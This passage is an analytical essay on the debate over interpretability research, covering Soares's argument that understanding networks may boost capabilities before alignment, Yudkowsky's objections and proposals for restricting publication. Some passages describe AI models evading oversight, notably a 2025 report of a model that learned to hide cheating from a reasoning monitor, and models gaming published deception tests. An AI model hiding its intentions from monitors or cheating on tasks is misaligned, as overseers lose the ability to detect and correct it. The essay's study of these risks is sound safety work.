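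Soares could praise interpretability and still consider it insufficient, because he did not think he needed much hope in a research program to want people working on it. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred approaches, each unlikely to succeed but mostly unrelated to the others, he would start to think the odds might be favourable. He described alignment as a problem of normal difficulty and blamed the bleak outlook on how few people were working on it. He promised to count interpretability as a real attempt on the central problem if ambitious researchers aimed it at the sharp left turn.

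### A multiplier for some other plan

Soares expected interpretability to be a "force-multiplier that awaits some other plan". Suppose someone proposed a training method meant to give an AI a stable goal. With interpretability tools, the inventor might confirm that the goal was present or see why a trial had failed, and could improve the method much faster than by watching the AI's behaviour alone. Without such a method, there would be nothing for the tools to improve. Soares placed current interpretability among the approaches that mostly don't address the core difficulty but might make things a little safer if other research solves it. He said the tools were still well worth building.

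Whether this undervalues interpretability depends largely on whether Soares is right about the sharp left turn. If capabilities grow gradually and alignment roughly keeps up, researchers can adapt their tools to each new generation of models and correct the faults they find. Most alignment work might then consist of this kind of checking, which is close to what Olah hoped for. If Soares is right, the tools and the corrections could fail together at the most dangerous moment, and only a method designed to keep working through the turn would help.

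### Three objections from *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's list, published a month before Soares's post, includes a few points about interpretability, not all of which depend on a sudden jump in capabilities.

*AGI Ruin* states in point 25 that nobody has any idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of a large model. Yudkowsky writes that graphs of where one layer of a network focuses its attention do not help answer whether the system was planning to kill everyone.

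Forum readers argued over a similar remark by Yudkowsky. One defended it by saying that nobody could write by hand the algorithms that a large language model has learned. Another thought this standard was far too high, since a person can know a great deal about a video game, and even alter it with the right software, without being able to make one. The second reader is right that partial knowledge counts, and research on small networks had already produced a fair amount of it. But Yudkowsky was mainly complaining that the available findings did not answer the important question.

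A result from 2025 came closer to answering it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of two Anthropic papers discussed on a podcast for the legal affairs site Lawfare (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), examined how a Claude model wrote rhyming couplets. The researchers found that the model often planned ahead, settling on candidate rhymes before it began the second line. In one case, they also showed that the plan affected what the model wrote. The model was heading for "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that concept, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept of green, it wrote one ending in "green".

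This weakens Yudkowsky's point considerably, since nobody could do this with a commercial model in 2022, but it does not refute it. The plan covered a few words, the researchers knew roughly what to look for, and the model had no reason to hide it. Their method also captured only part of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and took hours of human work. Nobody has shown that it would find a long-term plan in a system trying to conceal one.

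Point 26 supposes that interpretability reveals such a plan while the system is still too weak to carry it out. Yudkowsky writes that DeepMind might refuse to run the system, but Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world two years later. Knowing that one system is planning to kill people does not show how to build a stronger system that isn't. He says the discovery would only let humanity die "with more dignity", his phrase for improving the odds in a situation he expects to end badly anyway.

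In reply, Olah's proposal to audit systems and retrain after a failure might work if safe systems turn up often enough and the audit rarely misses an unsafe one. Suppose one training run in ten produces a safe system and the audit passes 1% of the unsafe ones. About 92% of the systems that pass will be safe. If only one run in a thousand produces a safe system, the same audit will pass about ten unsafe systems for every safe one. Yudkowsky believes that present methods would hardly ever produce a safe system at a dangerous level of capability. If he is right, even a very good audit would not be enough.

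A better reply is that understanding a failure can show how to fix it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* gives a small example, in which researchers used the pattern in a failing network's weights to build one that worked. This is the step that Yudkowsky said did not follow. But the task was modular addition, where the correct answers are known and researchers already understood the method. The repair also improved the network's ability and not its goals, so a similar repair in a much larger system would count as a gain in capabilities.

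Another reply to Yudkowsky's argument about competition is that clear evidence that a system was planning to kill people might persuade other developers to stop as well. In a preface to the 2021 discussion, he granted that some leading figures at companies such as DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was more worried about what would happen once the technology spread to people who wouldn't. Soares doubted in 2022 that governments would manage to coordinate. The value of such a warning therefore depends on how many others could build the same system and whether they would believe the evidence.

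In point 27, Yudkowsky considers what happens if developers penalize a system during training whenever a detector finds bad thoughts. The system can avoid the penalty by no longer having such thoughts or by having them in a form that the detector misses, and the training rewards both equally. He writes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Olah and his co-authors had given much the same warning about rewarding a network for reasoning that looks right.

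Developers can greatly reduce the problem by keeping the detector out of training and using it only for checking. But if they discard every system that fails and keep changing their methods until one passes, they are still selecting for systems that pass, although far more weakly than if they trained on the detector's output.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported an effect of this kind in a model that wrote out its reasoning. They penalized the model when a monitor found signs of cheating in the reasoning. The model partly learned to leave its intentions out of the text and kept cheating, and the researchers advised developers against putting strong pressure on written reasoning. This is only indirect evidence about interpretability tools, because the monitor read text and not the activity inside the network. Still, Yudkowsky's warning has held up well, and people who are much more optimistic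 about alignment now share it.

### The caveat of July 2022

All three objections concern how much interpretability can do for alignment, but in his July 2022 post Soares also raised the possibility that it could do harm. He repeated that he endorsed the work and thought it was getting the effort it deserved, then added in brackets that "some grim part" of him expected people to somehow use interpretability to boost capabilities "long before" it reached the level needed for the hardest problems.

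He presented this as a suspicion and did not explain how it would happen, but it fits his view of what alignment requires. He thought that to solve the central problem with interpretability alone, researchers would have to quickly understand an alien mind well enough to rebuild it. A company, however, might improve a model after finding a single fault in how it works. If most of the benefit for alignment comes only with that deeper understanding, while each smaller discovery improves capabilities, capabilities will gain first. Someone who expects the smaller discoveries to make AI safer as well, as Olah did, has much less reason to expect that order. Soares did not try to settle this in 2022, when the caveat took up only part of one sentence. He wrote a separate post about the idea the following year.

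## 2023: Soares's argument that successful interpretability becomes dangerous

In 2023, Soares wrote two posts about a suspicion he had mentioned in part of a sentence in July 2022. The first, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, appeared in the spring. It is a few hundred words long and mostly states his conclusions. He gave his reasons in October, in the first part of *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, posted under his forum name, So8res. Neither post gives the whole argument, but together they contain enough to reconstruct it.

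### A trade-off and a prediction

Soares made a weak claim and a strong one in the spring post. The weak claim is that interpretability research that helps people understand modern AI systems may also help someone build more capable ones, so there are reasons to keep some of the research private. He wrote the post mainly to make this acceptable to say, and he didn't want his own praise for interpretability to obscure the problem. He didn't say whether the reasons for privacy were strong enough to settle the matter, and left researchers to weigh the trade-off for themselves.

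Soares's strong claim is that better understanding of AI systems will yield large capability gains before large alignment gains. In the spring post, he guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that it needed to grow, which would be harder if it were closed off. But if it ever succeeded well enough to change humanity's prospects, he expected it to lead to serious capability improvements "before it saves us".

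Soares wanted researchers to go private before the large capability gains arrived, but he was not asking them to stop publishing in 2023. He was enthusiastic about closed sharing, in which people at different organizations exchange results freely but commit to not using them to advance capabilities. In his statement for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), a post in which researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan collected opinions on the question, he said that if it were all up to him, he would build a large interpretability community that kept its results from the rest of the world until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use them wisely.

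He granted that this would slow the research, but critics of secrecy considered the slowdown a much bigger problem than he did. He also thought that other work deserved more concern, and that anyone who wants researchers to keep AI insights private should start with the people who openly publish ways to make AI more capable.

A person can accept the weak claim without the strong one about ordering. One useful discovery would establish the weak claim, whereas the strong claim is a forecast about a whole field. In 2019 Olah granted that his work probably sped up capabilities, but he thought the benefit and the harm would come together and bet that the benefit would be larger. Hobbhahn and Chan also accept the trade-off, but think there is no general answer to whether a finding will help capabilities or alignment more.

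### Untangling a network

Soares begins his argument in the October post by guessing what researchers would see if they knew in detail how a large language model produces its answers. He thinks they would find a mass of coincidences and makeshift tricks that happen to work, and that they would be fascinated and horrified.

He bases this on other complicated systems that turn out to be messy inside. A company can look competent until someone learns about the feuds between its vice-presidents. A program may seem to run smoothly until a new programmer reads the code and finds decades-old workarounds. The human eye is back to front, with nerve fibres running in front of the cells that detect light. Soares thinks people should expect a trained network to be messy too, even before they have seen the details.

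Anyone trying to aim such a network at a goal would have to understand its messy internal workings. They might find, for example, that when a user asks for a result, nothing in the network resembles caring about that result in a way that would still turn out well if the network became far more powerful. They would also see where the network wastes effort, makes mistakes or defeats its own purposes. Fixing those faults would help the network reach correct conclusions faster and more reliably. Soares therefore expects that the understanding people need to aim a network will also let them make it more capable.

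The argument so far supports only the weak claim. To support the ordering claim, Soares adds that faults in how a network works are probably easier to see than faults in what it is trying to do. He calls this a guess and doesn't defend it at length. One plausible reason is that engineers can recognize many faults because they know the right answer. If a network makes a mistake in arithmetic, they can trace the mistake and check whether a repair worked. They have no similar way to check the goals of a system that may behave well in every test for reasons of its own.

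In a very small example, Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the modular-addition network's five frequencies to check their explanation, and the network's error dropped as a by-product. They learned nothing about aiming AI, because a network that adds numbers has no goals worth worrying about. But they also didn't find the kind of horror Soares describes, since the network's method was orderly apart from some noise.

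In a footnote to *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares makes an exception for an AI that is already correcting its own flaws and improving its own architecture. If researchers could freeze such a system and understand it completely, they might find little left to improve, but they could still see that it was pursuing something other than what they wanted. This understanding would help alignment and do little for capabilities. Soares does not find this reassuring, because he predicts that people in this position would be about to die.

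The exception also shows that the argument depends on improvements that nobody has made yet. If engineers have already removed most of a network's waste by other means, interpretability will lead to fewer capability gains, even if the network cannot improve itself.

Soares also applies the argument outside interpretability. Some people hope to use AI systems for alignment research, but he expects those systems to help with capabilities long before they can help with alignment. Others expect alignment to become much easier once there is a general AI to study. He agrees, but thinks destroying the world will also become much easier. In each case, people trying to align AI produce knowledge that others can use to make it more capable, so alignment stays behind. Soares no longer thought people could finish alignment before dangerous capabilities arrived, unless they made extraordinary theoretical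 advances, which is partly why he called for a complete stop in the same post.

### The argument in six steps

Soares doesn't number his premises. A reconstruction from the two posts needs six:

1. Trained networks contain a lot of waste and error that their developers cannot see.
2. Developers cannot reliably aim a network at a goal without understanding in detail how it works.
3. The understanding they need for this also shows how to make the network more capable.
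4. The first large capability gains require less understanding than the first large alignment gains.
5. If researchers publish what they learn, other people will use it to build more capable systems before anyone has learned enough to align them.
6. A sufficiently capable system that nobody has aligned will probably cause a catastrophe.

Most of these claims are empirical. Researchers can test the claim about waste by taking networks apart, and the claim that understanding improves capabilities by trying to use it. Whether capability gains need less understanding is also an empirical question, but it may not be answerable until both kinds of gain have happened. What other people will do with published results depends more on companies and their incentives than on networks.

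Whether detailed understanding is needed is partly a conceptual question, because it depends on what counts as reliably aiming a system. The claim about catastrophe is MIRI's general view of AI risk, which Soares supports with the sharp left turn and other arguments. That claim is empirical, but nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle it.

The weak claim requires only that understanding sometimes improves capabilities and that someone sometimes takes advantage of this. The ordering claim is the fourth step. Even together, the two claims don't show that publishing does more harm than good. Capability gains could come first but be small or slow to spread, and alignment researchers might still finish in time. The argument therefore also depends on published insights bringing dangerous AI so much closer that alignment researchers who work openly wouldn't finish in time.

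### How understanding could become capability

The most direct way to turn understanding into capability is to find a fault in an architecture and repair it. A transformer processes all the words in a passage together, so developers have to tell it the word order. Early models assigned a separate code to each position. Christopher Potts, an AI researcher and linguist at Stanford, writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that researchers found the limits of this method by carefully studying transformers and what they had learned. They then designed better methods, which he says helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts counts this as interpretability only in a broad sense, since much of the analysis was informal.

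Potts also mentions register tokens, which improved transformers that process images. These networks divide an image into patches. Researchers noticed some networks storing unrelated information in patches of plain background, as if using them for scratch paper. When the researchers added a few spare slots for this purpose, the problem went away. This is close to the kind of makeshift trick Soares had in mind. Finding it helped engineers improve the network but did not show whether a more powerful system would have the right goals.

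Interpretability could also speed up debugging. A developer who wants a particular behaviour from a model usually trains it, tests the outputs, changes something and tries again. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that each round would be much quicker if a tool could reliably show whether the network had learned a particular concept, or which circuit was responsible for a behaviour. A commenter on Soares's spring post wrote that a debugger for models is useful for almost any purpose.

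Finer control of behaviour is harder to classify. Another commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argued that effective alignment research is capabilities research almost by definition, because the ability to steer a powerful system is itself powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, offers some precedent. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and it then helped turn language models into popular products. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers who gave Hobbhahn and Chan an opinion, observed that RLHF was changing the world and that people were now hastily debating whether it had been good overall.

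Nanda said that interpretability might be used to improve RLHF, which could easily help both capabilities and alignment. He still thought researchers should practise using interpretability this way, partly to find out whether doing so would break the interpretability tools and make a model's failures harder to notice.

Nanda and Soares disagree about the ordering claim partly because they have different standards for alignment. If a model follows instructions more closely, Nanda can count this as progress in both alignment and capabilities. Soares wants an AI whose goals would remain good if it became far more powerful than people. In the October post he complains that companies use "alignment" for superficial results, such as a model that no longer says bad words. By his standard, almost any practical improvement in control counts as a capability gain, and large alignment gains hardly ever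 happen.

Spillover can also happen indirectly, when a finding gives someone else an idea. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capabilities papers that interpretability research had motivated this way. A commenter raised a more speculative possibility. They wanted to ask a model why it had done something and get a reliable answer. The model would have to be able to analyze its own workings to give one, and the commenter thought this might put it on a path to improving itself.

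### An invented example

The size of the spillover and the timing of secrecy matter as much as the order, as a simple example can illustrate. Suppose interpretability researchers gain one unit of understanding a year. Insights that improve capabilities begin at three units, but alignment needs eight. If nobody outside the field uses its results, dangerous AI arrives in year 9, one year after the researchers reach eight units.

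Now suppose that they publish everything and that each published unit above three brings dangerous AI forward by 0.8 years. Because understanding grows by one unit a year, the danger arrives in the year D for which

D = 9 − 0.8(D − 3).

This gives D = 11.4 ÷ 1.8, or about 6.3. The researchers have just over six units by then and need eight, so open research loses.

If each published unit brings the danger forward by only 0.15 years, the danger arrives in about year 8.2. The researchers finish in year 8, so open research wins by only a few months. The ordering claim is true in both cases, because capability insights begin at three units and alignment requires eight. With these numbers, the break-even point is 0.2 years per unit.

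Secrecy keeps the danger in year 9, as long as nothing leaks, but suppose it also slows the research to 85% of its normal speed. If the researchers are secretive from the beginning, they finish in year 9.4 (8 ÷ 0.85), which is too late. If they publish freely until they have three units and then work in secret, they finish in year 8.9 (3 + 5 ÷ 0.85), just in time.

| Policy | Cost of each published unit above three | Alignment ready | Dangerous AI arrives |
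|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 0.8 years | Year 8.0 | Year 6.3 |
| Publish everything | 0.15 years | Year 8.0 | Year 8.2 |
| Closed from the start | None | Year 9.4 | Year 9.0 |
| Closed at three units | None | Year 8.9 | Year 9.0 |

Closing at three units matches Soares's advice to let the field grow in the open and go private before the serious capability gains arrive, but it succeeds by only about six weeks. At the higher figure of 0.8 years per unit, the researchers would have to close between about year 2.3 and year 3.2. Any earlier and secrecy would slow them down for too long, while any later they would already have published too much. They would also have to recognize this period of about ten months while it was happening, with no way to measure units of understanding. One commenter on Soares's spring post suggested that researchers should "go dark once it feels like you're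 really getting somewhere".

Real discoveries also vary much more in their effects than these units do. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to have most of the effect on both alignment and capabilities. Their example is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them across overlapping patterns. A breakthrough in understanding this might greatly improve interpretability, but it might also lead to transformers that need a tenth of the computing power. They warn that publishing five minor results without causing harm is little evidence that publishing a major one will be safe.

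### Alignment insights might come first

One commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argued that aligning a network and perfecting it require different kinds of understanding. Engineers could turn a network into, in the commenter's words, a "gleaming wasteless machine" only if they knew its algorithms in fine detail, knew what problems it would face, and could search for better ways of solving them. To make a network that turns out well for people, they would need an architecture and a training plan that reliably produce certain broad properties. The commenter thought Soares was too quick to assume that nobody could understand those properties without understanding every underlying algorithm.

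People often rely on this kind of broad knowledge. For example, an engineer can predict the pressure in a gas tank without following any of the molecules. Another commenter hoped that researchers could learn to recognize the properties that matter for alignment across many systems, and pointed to Wentworth's work on abstractions and Christiano's work on getting an AI to report what it knows. But neither commenter had a working method. The comparison with gas may also not hold, because gas obeys simple laws at large scale and nobody knows whether the goals of a very capable AI do.

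Some interpretability work may help safety without showing anyone how to improve a network. Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational discoveries about neural networks the riskiest, because such discoveries can change how people design and train networks. They see less risk in detection methods such as probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to find out whether a network's internal activity contains some piece of information. Finding one more circuit of a familiar kind carries very little risk. If researchers could build a reliable lie detector with probing, they might get a large safety benefit before they understood enough to improve the architecture. Soares would probably answer that catching a lie doesn't create an honest system, a point Yudkowsky had made about finding a dangerous plan.

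The best support for Soares comes from an interpretability researcher identified in the post only as Lucius. He thinks proper alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performs roughly as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He doubts that current architectures are anywhere near the best that existing hardware and data allow, since researchers found them mostly by poorly informed guesswork. He expects that anyone who understood language models that well would be at high risk of producing massive capability improvements.

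A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* went further and argued that alignment and strong AI belong to a single "tech tree", a term from strategy games in which players must discover some technologies before others. The commenter didn't expect a theory of neural networks to divide neatly into a part for alignment and a part for building strong AI, just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide neatly into a part for bombs and a part for reactors. The commenter also thought that aiming a powerful system is probably harder than creating one, so anyone who solved alignment would have learned most of what they needed to build strong AI.

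If alignment requires this much understanding, it is hard to see how the large capability gains could come second. If less is enough, the ordering claim might still be true but not very important. In the invented example, suppose alignment needs five units instead of eight. Researchers who publish everything will finish in year 5. Even at the higher rate of 0.8 years per unit, their publications will only have moved the danger to year 7.4 by then.

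Later evidence slightly supports Soares. In 2025 Potts listed several ways in which analysis had improved models, but said he still could not point to a comparable success in safety. He defined interpretability broadly, though, and the improvements were much smaller than the dramatic gains that would make Soares's warning urgent.

### Trial and error might find the faults more cheaply

Another objection is that companies have little need for interpretability if they can improve models without it. Hobbhahn and Chan observed that most capability advances came from broad ideas and trial and error, and that detailed studies of particular networks had contributed very little. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. Casper pointed out that many methods make networks less capable. For instance, forcing a network to pass information through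 a narrow bottleneck can make it easier to interpret but tends to make it worse at its task. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* said that ideas inspired by interpretability had not gone on to improve leading models as those models grew, although a single exception could have a very large effect.

If companies would soon have found the same improvements anyway, publishing an explanation doesn't bring dangerous AI much closer. In the example, the original date of year 9 would already account for most of the gains, so each published unit would move that date forward by almost no time.

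Soares seems to concede part of this. Early in the October post, he writes that the fastest way to more powerful systems will probably continue to be one that reveals little about how they work. It is not obvious how this fits with his expectation that a science of AI would make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. The most natural reading is that trial and error is fastest only for people who don't understand their systems. On that reading, the danger begins only when interpretability becomes good enough to compete with trial and error, and nobody knows when that will be or whether alignment will have benefited by then.

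Interpretability's past effects may be a poor guide to its future ones, because it was still too weak to be much use to anyone. Hobbhahn and Chan think its value for capabilities is likely to be proportional to its value for alignment. If so, the lack of capability gains up to 2023 mainly shows that the field was undeveloped, and gains could begin once it improved. Nanda likewise thought that interpretability had so far done little for capabilities or alignment because researchers were not yet good at it.

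Trial and error may also become less attractive as models grow. A commenter on Soares's spring post had doubted that interpretability would lead to capability advances, but took the idea more seriously after talking to Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka and others had pointed out that larger models make each experiment more expensive. A team that can afford thousands of attempts with small networks might afford only a few with a very large one, so it would have good reason to find out why an attempt failed before paying for the next.

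Even when experiments are easy to run, someone has to think of a promising change to test. Potts argues that making models with the old position codes larger would not have been enough to handle today's long inputs, and that researchers had to identify what was going wrong. He uses the example against a popular reading of the "bitter lesson", an essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton observes that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Potts replies that researchers can use interpretability to find out where a simple method fails, without building their own theories about language or vision into the network.

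There may also be less waste to remove than Soares supposes. One commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* objected that he treats neural networks as if they were as fragile as an airliner, which may stop working without a few of its parts. When researchers disable part of a network, later parts often correct the resulting errors without further training. Natural selection similarly worked around the problem of the back-to-front eye. This is a good reply to the suggestion that a messy network must be close to failure, but it is less convincing as a reply to the claim about waste. A network that can do without some of its parts may have more than it needs, and an engineer who understood it could perhaps make it smaller and cheaper to run.

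### Safer designs might also be more capable

Soares treats a capability gain as a harm, but it might be a benefit if it draws developers towards systems they can align. A commenter on the spring post hoped for a negative "alignment tax", the field's term for the extra burden of making a system safe. Aligned systems would then improve faster than others, and even careless companies would want to copy them. Olah's bet on deliberate design depends on a similar hope. Another commenter thought that any capability advance based on interpretability ought to be interpretable itself.

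Hobbhahn and Chan think that if a breakthrough on superposition made transformers both cheaper to run and easier to understand, the result might be better than reaching the same capabilities through larger models and guesswork. But they doubt the advantage would last, because others would quickly add changes found by trial and error, which could make the new design hard to interpret again. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* warned that someone who builds a general AI from well-understood components may still not understand the whole.

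The commenter who hoped for a negative tax expected that alignment researchers who discovered such a design might suddenly have the most capable systems in the world. They would then have to decide how much to share and whether to build something far more powerful than anyone else had. The commenter thought their lead would probably reduce the overall risk, because they would at least care about alignment, but did not expect the risk to fall to zero.

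Researchers may even need some capability gains before they can make progress on control. The commenter who objected to Soares's view of fragile networks argued that the Wright brothers spent much of their effort on making better gliders, although their story is sometimes told as one of solving steering before adding an engine. They tested the accepted figures for aerodynamics, found that many were wrong and collected their own. By this account, they solved control quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on. If AI is similar, capability gains will come first because alignment depends on them, and holding them back could delay alignment too. The comparison is less reassuring about what happens next, since the brothers could repair a damaged glider and nobody else was racing to fly a larger version whose failure would endanger everyone.

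The invented example also shows what a safer design would have to achieve. Suppose each published unit above three still brings the danger forward by 0.8 years, but the published discoveries lead companies to adopt designs that are easier to align and need six units of understanding instead of eight. Open research then finishes in year 6, a few months before dangerous AI would have arrived. If only some companies adopt the new designs, the others can use the same discoveries to improve systems that still need all eight units, and they will have dangerous AI in year 6.3.

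## 2023 and 2024: the dispute over publishing interpretability research

Soares did not want interpretability researchers who stopped publishing to work alone. He proposed that they share results privately, through a cross-organization network whose members would commit not to use the results to advance capabilities.

He conceded that secrecy had drawbacks. He also accepted that publishing could in principle bring advanced AI closer and still improve humanity's odds, though he suspected that in practice it did not. He admitted he had no good solutions.

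Members of the network would agree to limit whom they told about the results and what they did with them. The limit on use is harder to secure, because many interpretability researchers work for companies that build leading models. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's April 2023 post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, pointed out that Anthropic published the most interpretability research and had clearly not promised to avoid advancing capabilities. Others replied that its interpretability team was not trying to advance capabilities and probably chose its own research. The first commenter thought the team would still feel pressure to produce work that excited its colleagues. Even if the team made Soares's promise, it would have to keep some results from the rest of Anthropic, and Soares did not explain how that would work.

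He seems to have known how far off this was, since he described the community he would build if he had "magic coordination powers". Others suggested details. Lucius, the researcher who wanted to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, observed that organizations had almost no way to talk to each other securely. He suggested nondisclosure agreements with vetting or, failing that, honour-based ones, and he wanted them early because there would be less time later. A commenter on Soares's post proposed central lists of trusted people, shared rules for secure communication and perhaps a forum off the public internet. James Payor, who commented on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, imagined a site where authors choose their readers and legal documents forbid using the results for capabilities without permission, though he conceded that he could not quite picture it working.

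### Tools improve when people use them

A forum user called 1a3orn replied to Soares that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they think of interpretability as mostly theoretical. If one big insight were going to solve interpretability, a small group could keep that insight private without tremendous harm. But interpretability also produces tools, and people improve tools by using them. Cars and guns became good through many small changes. PyTorch, a software library that many researchers use to build neural networks, improved because thousands of people complained about it, corrected its documentation, added options or rewrote whole parts. 1a3orn hoped for an excellent interpretability library that everyone who used PyTorch would also use, and argued that a few dozen people sworn to secrecy would be unlikely to produce one.

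1a3orn thought such a library would probably increase capabilities, and compared two possible worlds five years in the future. In one, interpretability tools have moved capabilities forward by six months, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and does so to improve them. In the other, the tools do not exist and capabilities are six months behind those in the first world. 1a3orn preferred the world with the tools, but said this might be the wrong way to think about the problem.

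If publishing interpretability research brings dangerous AI forward by six months, it does not have to help alignment researchers much to be worthwhile. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in five years if the research were kept secret and in four and a half if it were published. Alignment researchers would have to work about 11% faster to get the same amount done, and a good, widely used library could plausibly help them that much. But the six-month figure is a guess. 1a3orn expects people to look inside models in order to improve them, which is how Soares expected the capability gains to come about, and those gains might bring dangerous AI forward by much more than six months.

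The comparison is also a little unfair to closed sharing. Members of Soares's network would still have interpretability tools, though worse ones than thousands of users would have helped to build. Researchers could release a library but keep quiet about the faults they found using it. This would preserve much of what 1a3orn wanted, although other users might soon find the same faults.

A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post asked whether people would publish a tool that explains every circuit in a network in easily understood terms, or keep it private for a while. Someone who otherwise strongly favoured publishing answered that this was unclear, because the main benefit of publishing was to speed up interpretability research, and such a tool would have more or less completed that research.

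Secrecy would also make it harder for the field to grow. Hobbhahn and Chan thought solving alignment would probably require many people to combine different approaches, which is difficult if they cannot read each other's work. Newcomers and people with few connections do not receive private documents. Academics need publications for their careers, and young organizations need them to persuade funders. Researchers who plan to publish also have a reason to check their findings more carefully, and readers may notice mistakes that the researchers missed. MIRI had expected several of these problems when it made its own research private in 2018, but it already had a reputation and donors, which many interpretability researchers in 2023 lacked.

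A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne argued that closed sharing would rule out most potential recruits from the department, because academics who cannot publish have little reason to change fields. Colleagues there were publishing many machine learning papers and would continue to publish. If they became interested in interpretability, they would probably choose topics that also helped capabilities, but the commenter thought this would still be better than their current work.

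### Who reads the research, and who is left doing it

Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, and both sides used this fact. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that it makes publishing very good for relative progress, since a useful paper can speed up a small field a lot and a large one hardly at all. Payor, by contrast, expected capabilities researchers to benefit more from whatever interpretability researchers released, because their side had so many more people and so much more money and attention. He admired Anthropic's published work on how transformers operate and was glad to have read it, but thought publishing it had probably done a good deal of harm. He would rather recruit people through workshops with invited guests.

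The numbers alone are not enough to choose between the two arguments. The first argument works well for a paper that teaches people how to study circuits, because the paper mainly helps those who study them. But a single capable reader could use an idea for a better architecture to make an improvement that everyone else can then copy. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that most people who see a paper at a machine learning conference will care more about capabilities than alignment, and that nobody can take back a published idea.

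Someone commenting on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* worried instead that restraint would leave the fastest-developing AI systems to the people least concerned about them. The commenter argued that the researchers who hold back are the ones who think alignment is a serious problem, while those who carry on are more likely to believe that capable systems will turn out aligned automatically and also tend to prefer sharing.

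*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, which Elliot McKernon wrote for the organization Convergence Analysis from Justin Shovelain's ideas, gives a partial answer. It concedes that companies might do the same research less cautiously and publicize it more recklessly if safety-minded people left. But it suggests that commercially minded researchers probably already vastly outnumbered safety-minded ones. If so, the field would behave much the same after the safety-minded people left, and they could do a lot of good elsewhere.

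This answer addresses the worry about recklessness better than the worry about who gets there first. A small group of cautious researchers may have little effect on the average paper but a large one on what a leading company does with its most powerful model. Soares's network would also keep them in interpretability, and members could continue to work on leading models if their employers accepted the conditions, which is far from certain.

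### Rules for deciding what to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan tried to find a rule that ordinary researchers could follow. According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, their discussion began partly because people were alarmed by H3, a new language model design that drew on interpretability research. They recommended "differential publishing", in which findings with a high potential to advance capabilities go first to a few trusted people and organizations, while those with a low potential go to everyone.

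They described four stages of sharing research, each with a larger audience than the last. A researcher can send a private document to a small circle, post on a forum such as LessWrong where many readers care about alignment, put a paper on a public preprint server, or submit it to a major conference. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community, so a forum post may achieve much of what a conference paper would. However, work shared at one stage can still reach a wider audience, as Nanda's work on modular addition did when it spread widely among academics after he described it on Twitter.

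Hobbhahn and Chan also considered harms unrelated to better architectures. If researchers publish their best tests for deception, developers may train models to pass those tests, leaving kinds of deception that nobody thought to test for. Future AI systems may also read about how people check them. Hobbhahn and Chan thought these risks mattered much less than capability gains, but suggested keeping some tests in reserve. They told researchers who were unsure about a finding to ask someone more senior, and beginners not to worry much about their first project.

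The people they consulted disagreed about whether publication was the right thing to regulate. One, identified only as Richard, wanted to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability research and thought there were much bigger things to worry about. Casper thought researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, and that anyone who does it should have no financial stake in the result. Nanda also cared more about which research people did than about what happened to it afterwards. He wanted a large field that valued real understanding over better scores, and he thought "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard for that field. His test was whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought trying to trace more indirect effects would mostly paralyse people.

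Shovelain and McKernon suggested that people consider safer areas of AI safety first, then safer topics within interpretability, and that those who continued with riskier work be careful about whom they told. They compared dangerous insights to the smallpox samples that a few secure laboratories keep in case they are needed. Viruses are easier to contain than ideas, though, because people cannot choose to unlearn an idea.

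They considered it much safer to find out what an AI values than how it plans, since knowing how it plans could help someone make it plan better. They also thought tools that explain AI to people were safer than tools that explain AI to itself, since the latter might help it self-improve. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, and a commenter replied that AI systems interpreting other AI systems might already be unavoidable. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* adds that the calculation changes if someone is going to deploy extremely powerful AI regardless. People would then need to know what it was doing, and it might be too late to worry about side effects.

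Nicholas Kross proposed stricter tests in May 2023. He called interpretability work dangerous if it makes AI more capable without making it more aligned, and offered four rules of thumb:

- Work is dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of an AI's thinking but no reliable way to change it.
- Work is dangerous if it makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train.
- Work is less dangerous if it makes a system that people rely on safer at the price of some power or generality.
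- Work is less dangerous if it helps people steer an AI's behaviour.

Kross reasoned that a passenger in a self-driving car heading for a wall gains nothing from a better estimate of the angle of impact. But the passenger might get out, or the manufacturer might recall the car, and auditing AI systems could be useful in the same way. Hobbhahn and Chan put detection methods among the safer kinds of interpretability, so a lie detector that cannot stop a model from lying would do well by their criteria and badly by Kross's. Kross also counted steering in a project's favour, although Nanda expected it to improve capabilities too.

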